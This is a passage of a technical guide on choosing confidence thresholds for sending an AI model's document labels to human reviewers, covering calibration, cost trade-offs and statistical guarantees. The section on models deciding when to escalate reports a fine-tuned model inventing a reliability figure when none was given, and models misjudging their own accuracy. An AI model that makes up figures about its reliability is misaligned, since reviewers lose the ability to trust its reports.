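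Calibration matters when the threshold comes from a formula. Suppose each score from the insurer's model is the square root of the true probability that the model is right, so documents it gets right 81 percent of the time score 0.90. If the insurer applied the calculated threshold of 0.851 to these scores, it would escalate only 5.5 percent of documents, and system accuracy would be 91.8 percent. If it instead set the threshold by counting errors on a labelled sample, it would choose 0.922 and send the clerks the same documents as in the original example.

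Better calibration doesn't always mean less review. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a model built to return calibrated probabilities, on 1,373 medical examination questions. Jev's calibration error was 0.063 and GPT-6 Sol's was 0.146. When GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, it was right only 41 percent of the time. Yet for both models, the most confident half of the answers was about 94 percent accurate. Jev's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, but GPT-6 Sol got more questions right overall, 82.7 percent against 74.8.

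On 915 difficult diagnostic cases, Jev's confidence scores were poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.645. A sixth of its answers had confidence of at least 0.9, and about one in four of those was wrong. GPT-6 Sol had confidence that high on 71 percent of the cases and was right on 91 percent of them, a gap that no choice of threshold could have closed.

### Signals and what they cost

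*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) groups 27 ways of estimating a language model's confidence by whether they use token probabilities, agreement between several answers, or the model's self-assessment. An organisation can also use a second model to estimate confidence, or train a small predictor that combines several signals.

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token as it writes. If the insurer gives each document type a one-token code and has the model reply with the code alone, the probability of the chosen code can serve as the confidence. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely codes. A page with a probability of 0.83 for invoice and 0.10 for receipt has a margin of 0.73. Neither number requires another call, but some services don't supply all the token probabilities. Madrid-García and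 Merino-Barbancho requested them from GPT-6 Sol with reasoning turned off and received an incomplete set.

Decision models such as Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, do only this part of the work. They read the case and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, report results for one from their company, Fastino, on a public leaderboard's test questions:

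| Threshold | Escalated share | Errors among automated answers | System accuracy, reviewers 98% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 8% | 93.4% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 5% | 96.0% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.6% | 97.7% |

The last column comes from adding reviewers to the published results. Meeting a 95 percent target would require reviewing between 24 and 32 percent of cases. For a model this accurate, the worked example's family of curves would put that share at 45 percent.

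An insurer that changes decision models can't keep its old threshold, because a score of 0.9 may mean something quite different with the new model. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 questions. Among answers scored 0.90 or higher, the error rate was 1.7 percent for the best model and 12.8 percent for the worst.

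**Stated confidence** is the easiest signal to obtain, because it only requires asking the model for a number from 0 to 100. Small models rate their own confidence badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Recent frontier models do better on some tasks. In *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), AI agents answered questions about land-cover change from raw satellite data and gave a confidence with each answer. The AUROC was 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 for GPT-6.1 Terra, all slightly above the worked example's 0.76. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 0.70. Terra had a higher AUROC than Opus but was less accurate, at 78 percent against 89 on a single run, so it isn't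 necessarily the better choice.

The quality of stated confidence also changes with the task. Three studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer of 2026:

- In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.
- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested agents on questions they had to research, it stated a confidence of 90 or more for 123 answers in one condition. The average was 98.5 percent, and 83 percent of the answers were right.
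- In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which asked models to match texts to their authors' ages, its confidence had no measurable relation to whether it was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

A good result on someone else's task is thus weak evidence about invoices and receipts.

**Agreement between repeated answers** treats a label as more certain if the model gives it every time. This method works without access to token probabilities, but it misses errors that the model makes consistently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on 100 trivia questions for two model families. Agreement with three further answers gave AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79, while stated confidence gave 0.96 and 0.94. One model repeated the same wrong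 answer every time on four of its nine errors. With so few errors, the AUROCs are imprecise, though the gap is large. Agreement among a handful of answers also produces only a few distinct scores, so many labels receive the same score.

In that experiment, when Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for a confidence score without changing its meaning, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4 to 9 percent of answers. The insurer should settle the wording before it sets the threshold, and reset the threshold if the wording changes.

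**Checking the finished answer** takes another call to the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes a version in which the model is shown its own answer and must reply "True" or "False". The probability of "True" becomes the confidence score. The software adds up the probabilities of variants such as "true" and "TRUE" so that spelling doesn't lower the score.

A second model can do the checking instead, which helps if it makes different mistakes. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), an AI agent works through a patient's record and proposes a diagnosis, and a decision model then estimates the probability that the diagnosis is right. The insurer would have to compare its threshold with the probability that the label is right, which can differ from the checker's confidence. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines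 a checker's confidence as the probability of whichever verdict it gives. If a checker puts the chance that a label is right at 0.05, its confidence in its own verdict is 0.95, but the label has to go to a clerk.

The next table gives rough costs at the worked example's prices, assuming 5,000 input tokens per document and no caching. The last column divides the extra cost by the $2 price of a review.

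| Signal | Extra cost per document | Reviews it must save per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | none |
| Stated confidence in the same reply | $0.0001 | fewer than 1 |
| Check by a decision model or a light model | $0.0002 to $0.0005 | fewer than 1 |
| Check by the same model | $0.01 | 5 |
| Five answers instead of one | $0.08 | 40 |

The cheap check works only if the second model can read the page. Jev accepts only text, so the insurer would first have to transcribe its photographs.

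Published comparisons don't settle which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists some studies that favour stated confidence, others that favour token probabilities and others that favour agreement. It also shows that the best signal can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. A more direct test is to try the inexpensive signals on one labelled sample and compare the share of cases that must be escalated with each to reach the target.

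### Training a predictor of errors

An organisation with enough labelled cases doesn't have to choose a single signal. *LLM Performance Predictors*, presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, trained a separate small model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision was right.

*LLM Performance Predictors* had nine language models judge whether texts or short videos broke a content rule. Each model replied with one digit meaning yes, no, not enough evidence, or not covered by the rule. The predictor was a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small, and its inputs were the token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" replies. Those replies also help decide the next step, since a lack of evidence calls for an experienced reviewer and an unclear rule calls for a change to the guidelines.

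On texts, the predictor ranked answers better than the best token signal for all seven models. The largest gain was for GPT-4o mini, whose AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93. Escalated cases fell from 331 to 148, out of about 900. The published scores imply that those 148 reviews caught nearly 100 of the 135 errors, compared with about 110 for the 331 reviews.

For GPT-4o, the ranking hardly changed (0.906 against 0.905). Reviews fell from 275 to 151, but errors caught also fell, from about 115 to 90. Most of that change came from using a different threshold, which the organisation could have done without training anything.

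The savings are smaller than they look. The paper reports that for GPT-4o mini the predictor cut the cost from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for no review. The paper's formula subtracts the cost of an error each time a reviewer catches one, but a caught error never incurred that cost. Reviews and missed errors together cost roughly $125 with the predictor, about the same as with no review. This is unsurprising because an error in this study costs only about 1.5 times as much as a review. The evidence for better ranking still stands, and better ranking would be worth more to an organisation whose errors cost ten times as much as a review.

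The predictor also needs labeled cases to train on. The researchers used about 3,500 for texts and 800 for videos. On videos, it ranked answers worse than the best token signal for six of the nine models, though for most of them the difference was under one percentage point. At $2 a label, 3,500 labels would cost the insurer $7,000. If the predictor spared the clerks 50 reviews per thousand documents, the insurer would recover that cost after about 70,000 documents.

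Token probabilities contributed most to the predictor for most models, and leaving out stated confidence raised the study's cost measure by 5 to 15 percent. However, Yu and colleagues found that richer signals did not beat calibrated confidence on the Columbia River data.

### Correcting the scores

Once the insurer has picked a signal, it can use labelled documents to turn the raw score into a probability. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve. It first converts the score s into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and then fits two numbers, A and B:

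calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × log-odds + B))

If the labelled sample gives A = 0.5 and B = 0, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. An A below 1 corrects for overconfidence by pulling extreme scores towards the middle. B shifts all the scores up or down.

Temperature scaling is a simpler method than Platt scaling, with one adjustable number. With two possible answers, it is Platt scaling with B fixed at zero, so it can't move a score across 0.5, a serious limit when a model is confident but usually wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* reports a calibration error of 0.687 for Gemma3-1B, a very small model, on the same science questions. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

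Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It requires only that calibrated confidence never falls as the raw score rises. Wherever the labelled sample breaks that rule, the method merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their joint accuracy. Suppose the insurer has 600 labelled documents whose raw scores take five values:

| Raw score | Documents | Labelled correctly | Share correct | Calibrated confidence |
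|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 86 | 86% | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 82 | 82% | 0.84 |
| 0.98 | 150 | 141 | 94% | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 196 | 98% | 0.98 |

The model was less accurate on documents scored 0.95 than on those scored 0.90. Isotonic regression pools the two groups, in which 168 of 200 labels were right, and assigns 0.84 to both. The other groups are already in order, so it assigns each its own accuracy.

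The correction changes which documents clerks review if the insurer sets its threshold by the price of an error. At $20 an error, the threshold is 0.88. Clerks would review only the 50 documents in the first row if the insurer used raw scores, but calibrated scores would add the 200 in the merged group. Those extra reviews would cost $400 and cut the expected errors from 32 to 4, saving $560 in error costs.

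According to *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), Platt scaling is too rigid when a score's errors don't fit its curve, and isotonic regression can overfit to noise when labels are scarce. Isotonic regression also creates ties, where documents with different raw scores get the same calibrated confidence. Across 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, it reduced an average of 20 confidence levels to 5, and to one in the worst cases, while Platt scaling kept them all. The insurer can still use the raw score to break these ties.

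A few dozen labels can be enough to fit a simple correction to confidence scores. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev sort customers' messages into 77 topics. Jev was right on 79.5 percent of them, but its average confidence was 88.1 percent. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5 percent of the time, compared with only 44 percent for those between 0.6 and 0.7. Temperature scaling fitted to 50 labels cut the typical calibration error on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 labels cut it only to 0.058. Since the extra labels barely helped, reducing the remaining error probably requires a more flexible curve. With a threshold set for 95 percent accuracy on automated cases, 58 to 60 percent of messages could be handled without a person.

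The same correction would be wrong for another task. Islam cites *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of Jev on police reports of car crashes, where Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough. The correction there had to move the scores closer to 0 or 1, and it cut the calibration error from 0.023 to 0.007.

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) reports the broadest test. It evaluated 18 guardrails (models that screen text for harmful content) from four families on ten benchmarks. Their calibration errors ranged from 6 to 28 percent before correction. Platt scaling, isotonic regression or temperature scaling reduced the errors to below 2.5 percent in most cases. Using calibrated scores to pass uncertain texts from a small guardrail to one four times its size cut computing cost by 55 percent, with accuracy within a point of the larger guardrail's.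 Kotte's cascade also uses isotonic regression.

These corrections barely change how the scores rank decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in an object-placement task. The model's token probabilities averaged 97 percent, but it was right 53 percent of the time. Temperature scaling reduced the average confidence to 53 percent and the calibration error from 0.442 to 0.157. The AUROC was 0.64 before scaling and 0.62 after, so a person would still have had to review about as many decisions to reach any given accuracy.

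*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) measured how recalibrating the score affects workload across 35 datasets, for a system that sends cases to a simpler model when that seems safe. In one setting, isotonic regression lowered the calibration error from 0.184 to 0.048, but the share of cases that could go to the simpler model fell from 45 to 40 percent. Raising that share would have required a score that ranks cases better.

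A low average error can also hide large errors that cancel out. Allahyar and colleagues report a calibration error of 2.0 percent overall for their decision model, but 7.5 percent on general knowledge questions. The insurer should check calibration separately for each of its main document types and repeat the check from time to time, because scores can become less accurate as the documents change.

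### Models that decide when to escalate

An organisation could skip the score and tell the model to ask a person when it is unsure. The model then applies an implicit threshold that nobody chose. *Act or Escalate?* measured these thresholds in eight language models from four families, using records of real decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations.

Each model first made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt included a fact indicating how reliable the prediction was, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a similar credit score had been approved. The researchers varied this figure to find each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5 mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5 nano. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds above 100 percent on the fitted line, which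 means that they escalated more than half the time even when the prediction was almost certain. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also unreliable. Without the reliability figure, 66 percent of the comparisons showed overconfidence. GPT-5 mini's escalation behaviour implied an average accuracy of 80 percent, close to the true 78 percent, but under individual conditions the implied accuracy was up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

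The researchers then told two models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75 percent the right threshold. They counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Costs stated | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| More reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

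Fine-tuning worked better than either. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in every test except one borderline case, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. When the prompt left out the reliability figure, the model invented one, and its score fell to about 84 percent.

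The fine-tuned model had learned to apply the threshold formula to a probability it was given. An insurer's software can do that arithmetic without any training, and its managers can move the threshold from 0.85 to 0.88 by changing one number. The eight models are also older than those on sale in late 2026, so their thresholds may not apply to newer ones. An insurer that lets an agent decide when to escalate can measure the agent's threshold the same way, by recording how often the agent escalates documents from each band of known accuracy.

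## Setting the threshold from a labelled sample

The counting procedure stops at the first threshold where 95 percent of the labelled documents end with the right answer. On new documents, that threshold falls short of 95 percent about half the time, because a sample gives only an estimate of the model's errors. The insurer can protect itself with a safety margin, which can be smaller if it buys more labels.

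### Why a threshold that passes can fail in use

At the true threshold of 0.851, documents that the model gets wrong and no one reviews make up 4.53 percent of the total. A sample of 2,000 documents contains 91 such errors on average, but chance alone can produce anything from about 72 to 109. If a sample has unusually few, a threshold that is too low appears to meet the target, and the insurer chooses it. In about one sample in six, true system accuracy at the chosen threshold would be 94.5 percent or less.

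Searching through many options makes this worse, because the search is more likely to select options that were lucky in the sample. Suppose the insurer has 50 labels for each of 20 document types and decides to automate every type that shows no errors. If the model is wrong on 5 percent of documents of every type, each type has an 8 percent chance of showing no errors, and there is an 80 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will show none.

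In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Li (2026) measured how often thresholds fail in this way. They tested Jev and the open decision model Laya, mainly on working out what users of a voice assistant want. They treated a large set of labelled requests as the whole population, drew thousands of samples from it, chose a threshold on each sample and checked it against the full set. In 147 of 190 evaluations, the lowest threshold whose estimated accuracy on automated cases met the target failed in clearly more than 5 percent of samples. In the main tests, it failed in 39 to 53 percent of samples wherever the target was hard enough to matter.

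The same problem occurs when language models judge other models' writing. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), Jung, Brahman and Choi used 500 labelled cases to set thresholds for GPT-4 so that its verdicts would agree with people's at a chosen rate. Over 1,000 trials, thresholds based on the estimate alone reached that rate 47.5 percent of the time for summaries and 54.4 percent for chatbot answers.

The remedy is to compare the target with an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the estimate. A 95 percent upper bound is a figure calculated so that the true rate exceeds it in at most 5 percent of samples. If q is the share of errors in a sample of n documents, the bound is roughly

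q + 1.645 × √(q × (1 − q) / n)

With 74 errors in 2,000 documents, the estimate is 3.7 percent and the bound is 4.4 percent.

### PAC labelling

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, turn this idea into a procedure for labelling a large set of cases cheaply. Their paper ranks cases by the model's uncertainty. In terms of confidence, an insurer with a backlog of documents would follow these steps:

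1. Run the model on the whole backlog and record each label and its confidence.
2. Draw a random sample of documents and pay experts to label them.
3. For each possible threshold, count the sampled documents that the model would have handled alone and got wrong. Divide by the size of the whole sample, including the documents below the threshold.
4. Calculate the upper confidence bound on that share.
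5. Start at the highest threshold and move down. Stop when the bound first goes over the error limit, and keep the last threshold that passed.
6. Send every document below that threshold to the experts, and accept the model's labels for the rest.

With 95 percent confidence, the share of wrong labels in the finished set is then within the limit.

Step 4 calculates a bound for perhaps hundreds of thresholds. Testing that many would normally require a stricter bound on each, since every test is another chance for a threshold to pass by luck. PAC labelling doesn't need this correction, because lowering the threshold only adds automated cases, so the number of errors among them can't fall. Once a threshold is low enough to break the limit, every lower one breaks it too.

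The procedure can therefore end on a bad threshold only if it first accepts the highest bad one. The backlog determines which threshold that is before anyone draws a sample, so the bound for that threshold is too low in at most 5 percent of samples. Accepting further bad thresholds makes the error larger but no more likely.

Candès and colleagues tested the procedure on text labelled by GPT-4o and images labelled by ResNet-152, an image-recognition network. In another version, a router learns which of several models should label each case, and the threshold applies to the chosen model's confidence. They also ran a version that charged 1 unit for each expert label, 0.25 for each GPT label and 0.075 for each Claude label. At those prices, running GPT on every case saves money only if experts then label fewer than 75 percent of the cases. For Claude, the limit is 92.5 percent.

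In the experiments, bounds based on a normal approximation, like the formula above, let errors exceed the 5 percent limit. For labels that are either right or wrong, the binomial distribution gives an exact bound, which most statistics software can calculate. The approximation is still good enough for planning.

### When reviewers make mistakes

PAC labelling assumes that expert labels are always right, so the automated cases can use up the whole error limit. The insurer's clerks are wrong on 2 percent of escalated documents, and the insurer has to subtract those errors from the limit first. At the threshold of 0.851, the clerks' errors use 0.47 of the 5 percentage points, which leaves 4.53 for the model's errors. A higher threshold sends more documents to the clerks, which leaves slightly less of the limit for the model.

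The next table shows what a typical sample of 2,000 labelled documents would give.

| Threshold | Escalated share | Errors left for the model | Model's errors in the sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.851 | 23% | 4.53% | 4.53% | 5.30% |
| 0.860 | 26% | 4.49% | 4.18% | 4.92% |
| 0.872 | 29% | 4.42% | 3.73% | 4.42% |
| 0.880 | 32% | 4.37% | 3.42% | 4.09% |

The bound meets the limit at a threshold of about 0.872. The escalated share rises from 23 to about 29 percent, which adds $0.12 to the running cost of each document. With the exact binomial bound, the share is just under 30 percent. The extra reviews raise true system accuracy to 95.7 percent at that threshold. They prevent about seven errors per thousand documents, at a cost of roughly $17 per error prevented.

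The argument against a correction still holds when clerks make mistakes. Total errors are lowest at a threshold of 0.98 and keep rising as the threshold is lowered from there, so they cross the 5 percent limit only once.

This calculation treats the clerks' accuracy as known. If they made four mistakes in a test on 200 low-confidence documents, their true error rate could be as high as 4.5 percent. Using that upper bound instead of 2 percent would raise the escalated share to 38 percent. A test on 1,000 documents with 20 mistakes would lower the bound to 2.9 percent and the escalated share to 32 percent. Either of the two bounds could also be wrong, so together they give only 90 percent confidence.

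A better approach is to test the whole system at once. Clerks review the low-confidence documents in the sample under normal conditions, and the insurer counts every wrong final answer, whether it came from the model or a clerk. One bound then covers both kinds of error. About 30 percent of documents are escalated, so the clerks review only about 600 of the 2,000 in the sample.

The reference answers can also be wrong. If they are right 98 percent of the time, the sample will appear to contain about 27 errors that the model didn't make, on top of its 74 real ones. The insurer would then escalate far more than it needs to. It can remove most of these false errors by having someone recheck the 100 or so documents where the model's answer differs from the reference answer. This won't catch documents where both answers have the same mistake.

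*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a more formal correction for researchers who analyse automatically labelled data. Experts decide the answers for a randomly chosen part of the audit sample, and researchers use these answers to correct the ordinary human labels. In experiments where the ordinary labels carried useful information, this cut the typical estimation error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using the expert answers alone. The method is for statistical analyses, so an insurer would have to adapt it to set a threshold.

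### How many labels to buy

More labels reduce the margin and therefore the number of reviews. The cost of the margin per document is roughly its size multiplied by the implied price of an error:

1.645 × √(q × (1 − q) / n) × c_h / (h − t)

In the worked example, q is 0.0453 and the implied price is about $15.50, so the margin costs about $5.30 / √n per document. Halving that cost takes four times as many labels.

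At $2 a label, the best sample size depends on how many documents the insurer expects to process before it has to set the threshold again:

| Labels | Escalated share | Margin per document | Labels and margin, 100,000 documents | Labels and margin, 1 million documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35% | $0.23 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| 1,000 | 32% | $0.17 | $19,000 | $168,000 |
| 2,000 | 29% | $0.12 | $16,000 | $122,000 |
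| 5,000 | 27% | $0.07 | $17,000 | $85,000 |
| 10,000 | 26% | $0.05 | $25,000 | $73,000 |

If N is the number of documents, the total is lowest when

n = (2.65 × N / price of a label)^(2/3)

The best number of labels is about 2,600 for 100,000 documents and 12,000 for a million. If each document needs three readers for a reliable answer, a label costs $6, and the best number for 100,000 documents falls to about 1,250.

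An insurer that puts the cost of an error at $20 would use a threshold of 0.88 in any case, so it needs only enough labels to show that this threshold meets the target. About 1,000 are enough, and buying more wouldn't reduce the number of reviews. Labelling documents from the backlog itself also makes the labels cheaper, because nobody has to review those documents again.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar saving in a system where Jev compares answers and passes uncertain comparisons to GPT-6. When the number of labels used to set the threshold rose from 96 to 384, the median escalated share fell from 32 to 13 percent, and the measured risk fell from 5.2 to 2.9 percent.

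### Strict targets

An organisation needs a minimum number of labels to show that automated cases meet a strict accuracy target, even if the model makes no mistakes. If the model's accuracy were 99 percent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be 0.99^n, which first falls below 5 percent at 299 cases. The organisation therefore needs 299 labelled automated cases without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that accuracy is at least 99 percent.

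| Accuracy to show | Automated cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.5% | 598 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A 99 percent target requires 299 cases if the sample contains no errors, 473 if it contains one, and 628 if it contains two. In Brom and Li's tests with only 250 labels and a 99 percent target, no threshold could pass any of the rules based on a bound. The rule based on the estimate still produced a threshold, but it missed the target in 50 to 65 percent of trials.

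The minimum of 299 cases is too small for planning, because a model that is right 99.5 percent of the time has only a 22 percent chance of making no errors in that many cases. With 2,000 automated cases, the insurer could allow 12 errors, and the same model would pass about four times in five.

Only labelled documents that score above the threshold count towards these numbers. In the worked example, 9 percent of documents score above 0.99, so a random sample would need about 3,500 labelled documents to include 299 from that group. To check whether the group is safe to automate, the insurer can instead draw all 299 directly from it.

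### What other guarantees promise

PAC labelling limits errors as a share of all documents. Most related methods limit the error rate among automated documents, and meeting a 95 percent target that way requires escalating 32 percent of documents even without a margin. With 2,000 labels and a 95 percent bound, the share rises to about 42 percent, which adds $0.20 per document. The margin is wider because these methods estimate the error rate from only the automated part of the sample.

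Such a target also invalidates the argument that made a correction unnecessary. Lowering the threshold can reduce the error rate on automated documents, for instance if it adds documents of a clear type that the model labels accurately but with low confidence. A threshold may then miss the target even though a lower one meets it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure deals with this by testing only a few thresholds. It tries the middle of the sorted sample, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on, which takes 13 steps for 5,000 images. Each step may use only a thirteenth of the allowed chance of failure. Geifman and El-Yaniv set that chance at 0.1 percent, compared with 5 percent in the worked example. With a 2 percent error limit, their CIFAR-10 network classified 84.7 percent of the test images and was wrong on 1.5 percent of those.

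In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) test, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its error rate is too high. The organisation may use a threshold only if the sample provides enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. One option is to divide the allowed chance of failure among all the thresholds, but this makes each test very demanding. The alternative is to test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, usually from the highest down, and stop at the first failure. As in PAC labelling, each test can then use the full allowed chance of failure, because a bad threshold can be chosen only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test. The method can also enforce several targets at once, such as 95 percent on all documents and 94 percent on automated ones, by approving only thresholds that pass the test for every target.

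Brom and Li compared these rules on Portuguese requests, using 1,000 labels and a target of 99 percent accuracy on automated cases. The Laya model in the table had extra training on the task.

| Rule | Jev: automated share | Jev: samples that missed the target | Laya: automated share | Laya: samples that missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 85% | 39% | 95% | 41% |
| Learn then Test | 34% | 1.4% | 85% | 1.9% |
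| Geifman and El-Yaniv | 16% | 0.2% | 78% | 0.2% |

The guarantee reduces automation much more for Jev than for Laya. Jev's service rounds probabilities to two decimals, and nearly three quarters of its answers had a reported probability of exactly 1.00. A threshold can't separate these tied answers, so a few errors among them in the sample can rule out automation altogether.

Stopping at the first failure is important too. Brom and Li also tried a rule with a similar bound that kept the lowest passing threshold anywhere in the list. It automated more cases on average than Learn then Test in 128 of the 190 evaluations, but in one evaluation it missed the target in more than 5 percent of samples. In six, the miss rate was too close to 5 percent to tell whether it exceeded that limit. Learn then Test stayed within 5 percent in all 190.

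Jung and colleagues applied the same kind of sequence to a cascade of language models, with an exact binomial bound. Their guarantee covers only the cases that the models decide. They allowed a 10 percent chance of failure, and their thresholds met the target in about 91 percent of trials. For summaries, with a target of 90 percent agreement with people, the cascade decided 55.7 percent of cases. GPT-4 with an estimated threshold decided 57.7 percent, so the guarantee required little extra escalation there.

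A weaker guarantee limits the error rate only on average. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, compare each new case with the model's known errors in the labelled sample. If the model's confidence was as high as in the new case for very few of those errors, the new label is probably right. The method accepts as many labels as it can while keeping the expected share of wrong ones within the limit. On difficult mathematics problems with a 5 percent limit, 4.7 percent of the accepted answers were wrong, against 11.3 percent for a competing method. A single batch can still go well over the limit if others stay below it, so the guarantee may suit an insurer that cares about its yearly total of errors, but not one whose contract sets a minimum reliability for every month.

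| Method | What it limits | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| PAC labelling | Wrong labels among all cases | Holds with a chosen confidence |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Error rate on automated cases | Holds with a chosen confidence |
| Learn then Test | One or more error rates that the user defines | Holds with a chosen confidence |
| Trust or Escalate | Disagreement with people on cases the models decide | Holds with a chosen confidence |
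| Selective auto-labelling | Error rate on automated cases | Holds on average over many batches |

All these guarantees hold only if the cases they cover resemble the labelled sample. When the insurer works through a fixed backlog, PAC labelling meets this condition by drawing the sample from that backlog. Using the same threshold on next month's uploads requires assuming that they will be similar to the backlog. *HyPAC* (2026) adapts PAC labelling to new cases by setting the threshold on a separate labelled sample, so it also requires assuming that the new cases resemble that sample.

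Small differences between the labelled sample and later requests can break a guarantee. When Brom and Li applied their thresholds to other requests from the same collection, the trained Laya model's accuracy was 96.5 percent instead of 97.5. On those requests, thresholds set with Learn then Test missed the 99 percent target in 30 percent of samples, although the guarantee still held in four of the six cases they checked this way. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on another, and the guarantee held in more than 90 percent of trials. Their target was less strict, though, and a margin sized for sampling error can't be relied on to cover a change in the documents. The insurer should draw its sample at random from recent uploads, including blurred photographs, and keep checking the threshold on newly labelled documents as the uploads change.

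## Separate thresholds when some errors cost more than others

Most wrong labels cost the insurer $5, but a few cost $300 because the insurer pays a claim it should have refused. The calculations so far have used the $20 average. A threshold based on that average sends too few documents to review where errors are expensive and too many where they are cheap.

Suppose half of the model's labels, such as receipt and invoice, can lead to a payment. A wrong label costs $35 on average in that half and $5 in the other, whether the model or a clerk makes the mistake. If both halves have the worked example's confidence scores, the average error still costs $20. Chow's rule, h − c_h/L, then gives a threshold of 0.98 − 2/35, or 0.92, for payment labels and 0.98 − 2/5, or 0.58, for the others.

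| Rule | Threshold, payment labels | Threshold, other labels | Escalated share | System accuracy | Cost per document, including errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.88 | 0.88 | 32% | 95.9% | $1.46 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.92 | 0.58 | 25% | 93.8% | $1.23 |

Separate thresholds save $0.23 a document and need fewer reviews. They also leave more errors, because clerks no longer look for most of the errors that cost little. Payment labels end up 97.3 percent right and other labels 90.3 percent, so the system falls short of a 95 percent target for all documents. An insurer whose errors differ this much in cost would do better to set its target for payment labels alone.

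### Misses and false alarms

Many decisions have only two answers, yes and no. A wrong no is a miss and a wrong yes is a false alarm. If q is the probability that the right answer is yes, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept a no | q × L_miss |
| Accept a yes | (1 − q) × L_false |
| Send the case to a reviewer | c_h + (1 − h) × (q × L_miss + (1 − q) × L_false) |

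The last row adds the price of the review to the expected cost of a reviewer's mistake. The organisation should escalate whenever the model's chance of error, multiplied by the cost of that kind of error, exceeds this sum. Yu and colleagues prove that no other rule has a lower expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated and reviewers err equally often on both kinds of case. Their proof is that choosing the action with the lower expected cost for each case gives the lowest expected total.

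Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. If reviewers are always right, a no is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 1/100, and a yes when its chance is above 1/3, so the confidence thresholds are 0.99 for a no and 0.67 for a yes. With a shared threshold of 0.99, a yes that is 98 percent certain would go to review, at a cost of 1, to avoid an expected loss of 0.06. A shared threshold of 0.67 would accept a no with a 30 percent chance of being a miss, which is an expected loss of 30 that a review costing 1 would have prevented.

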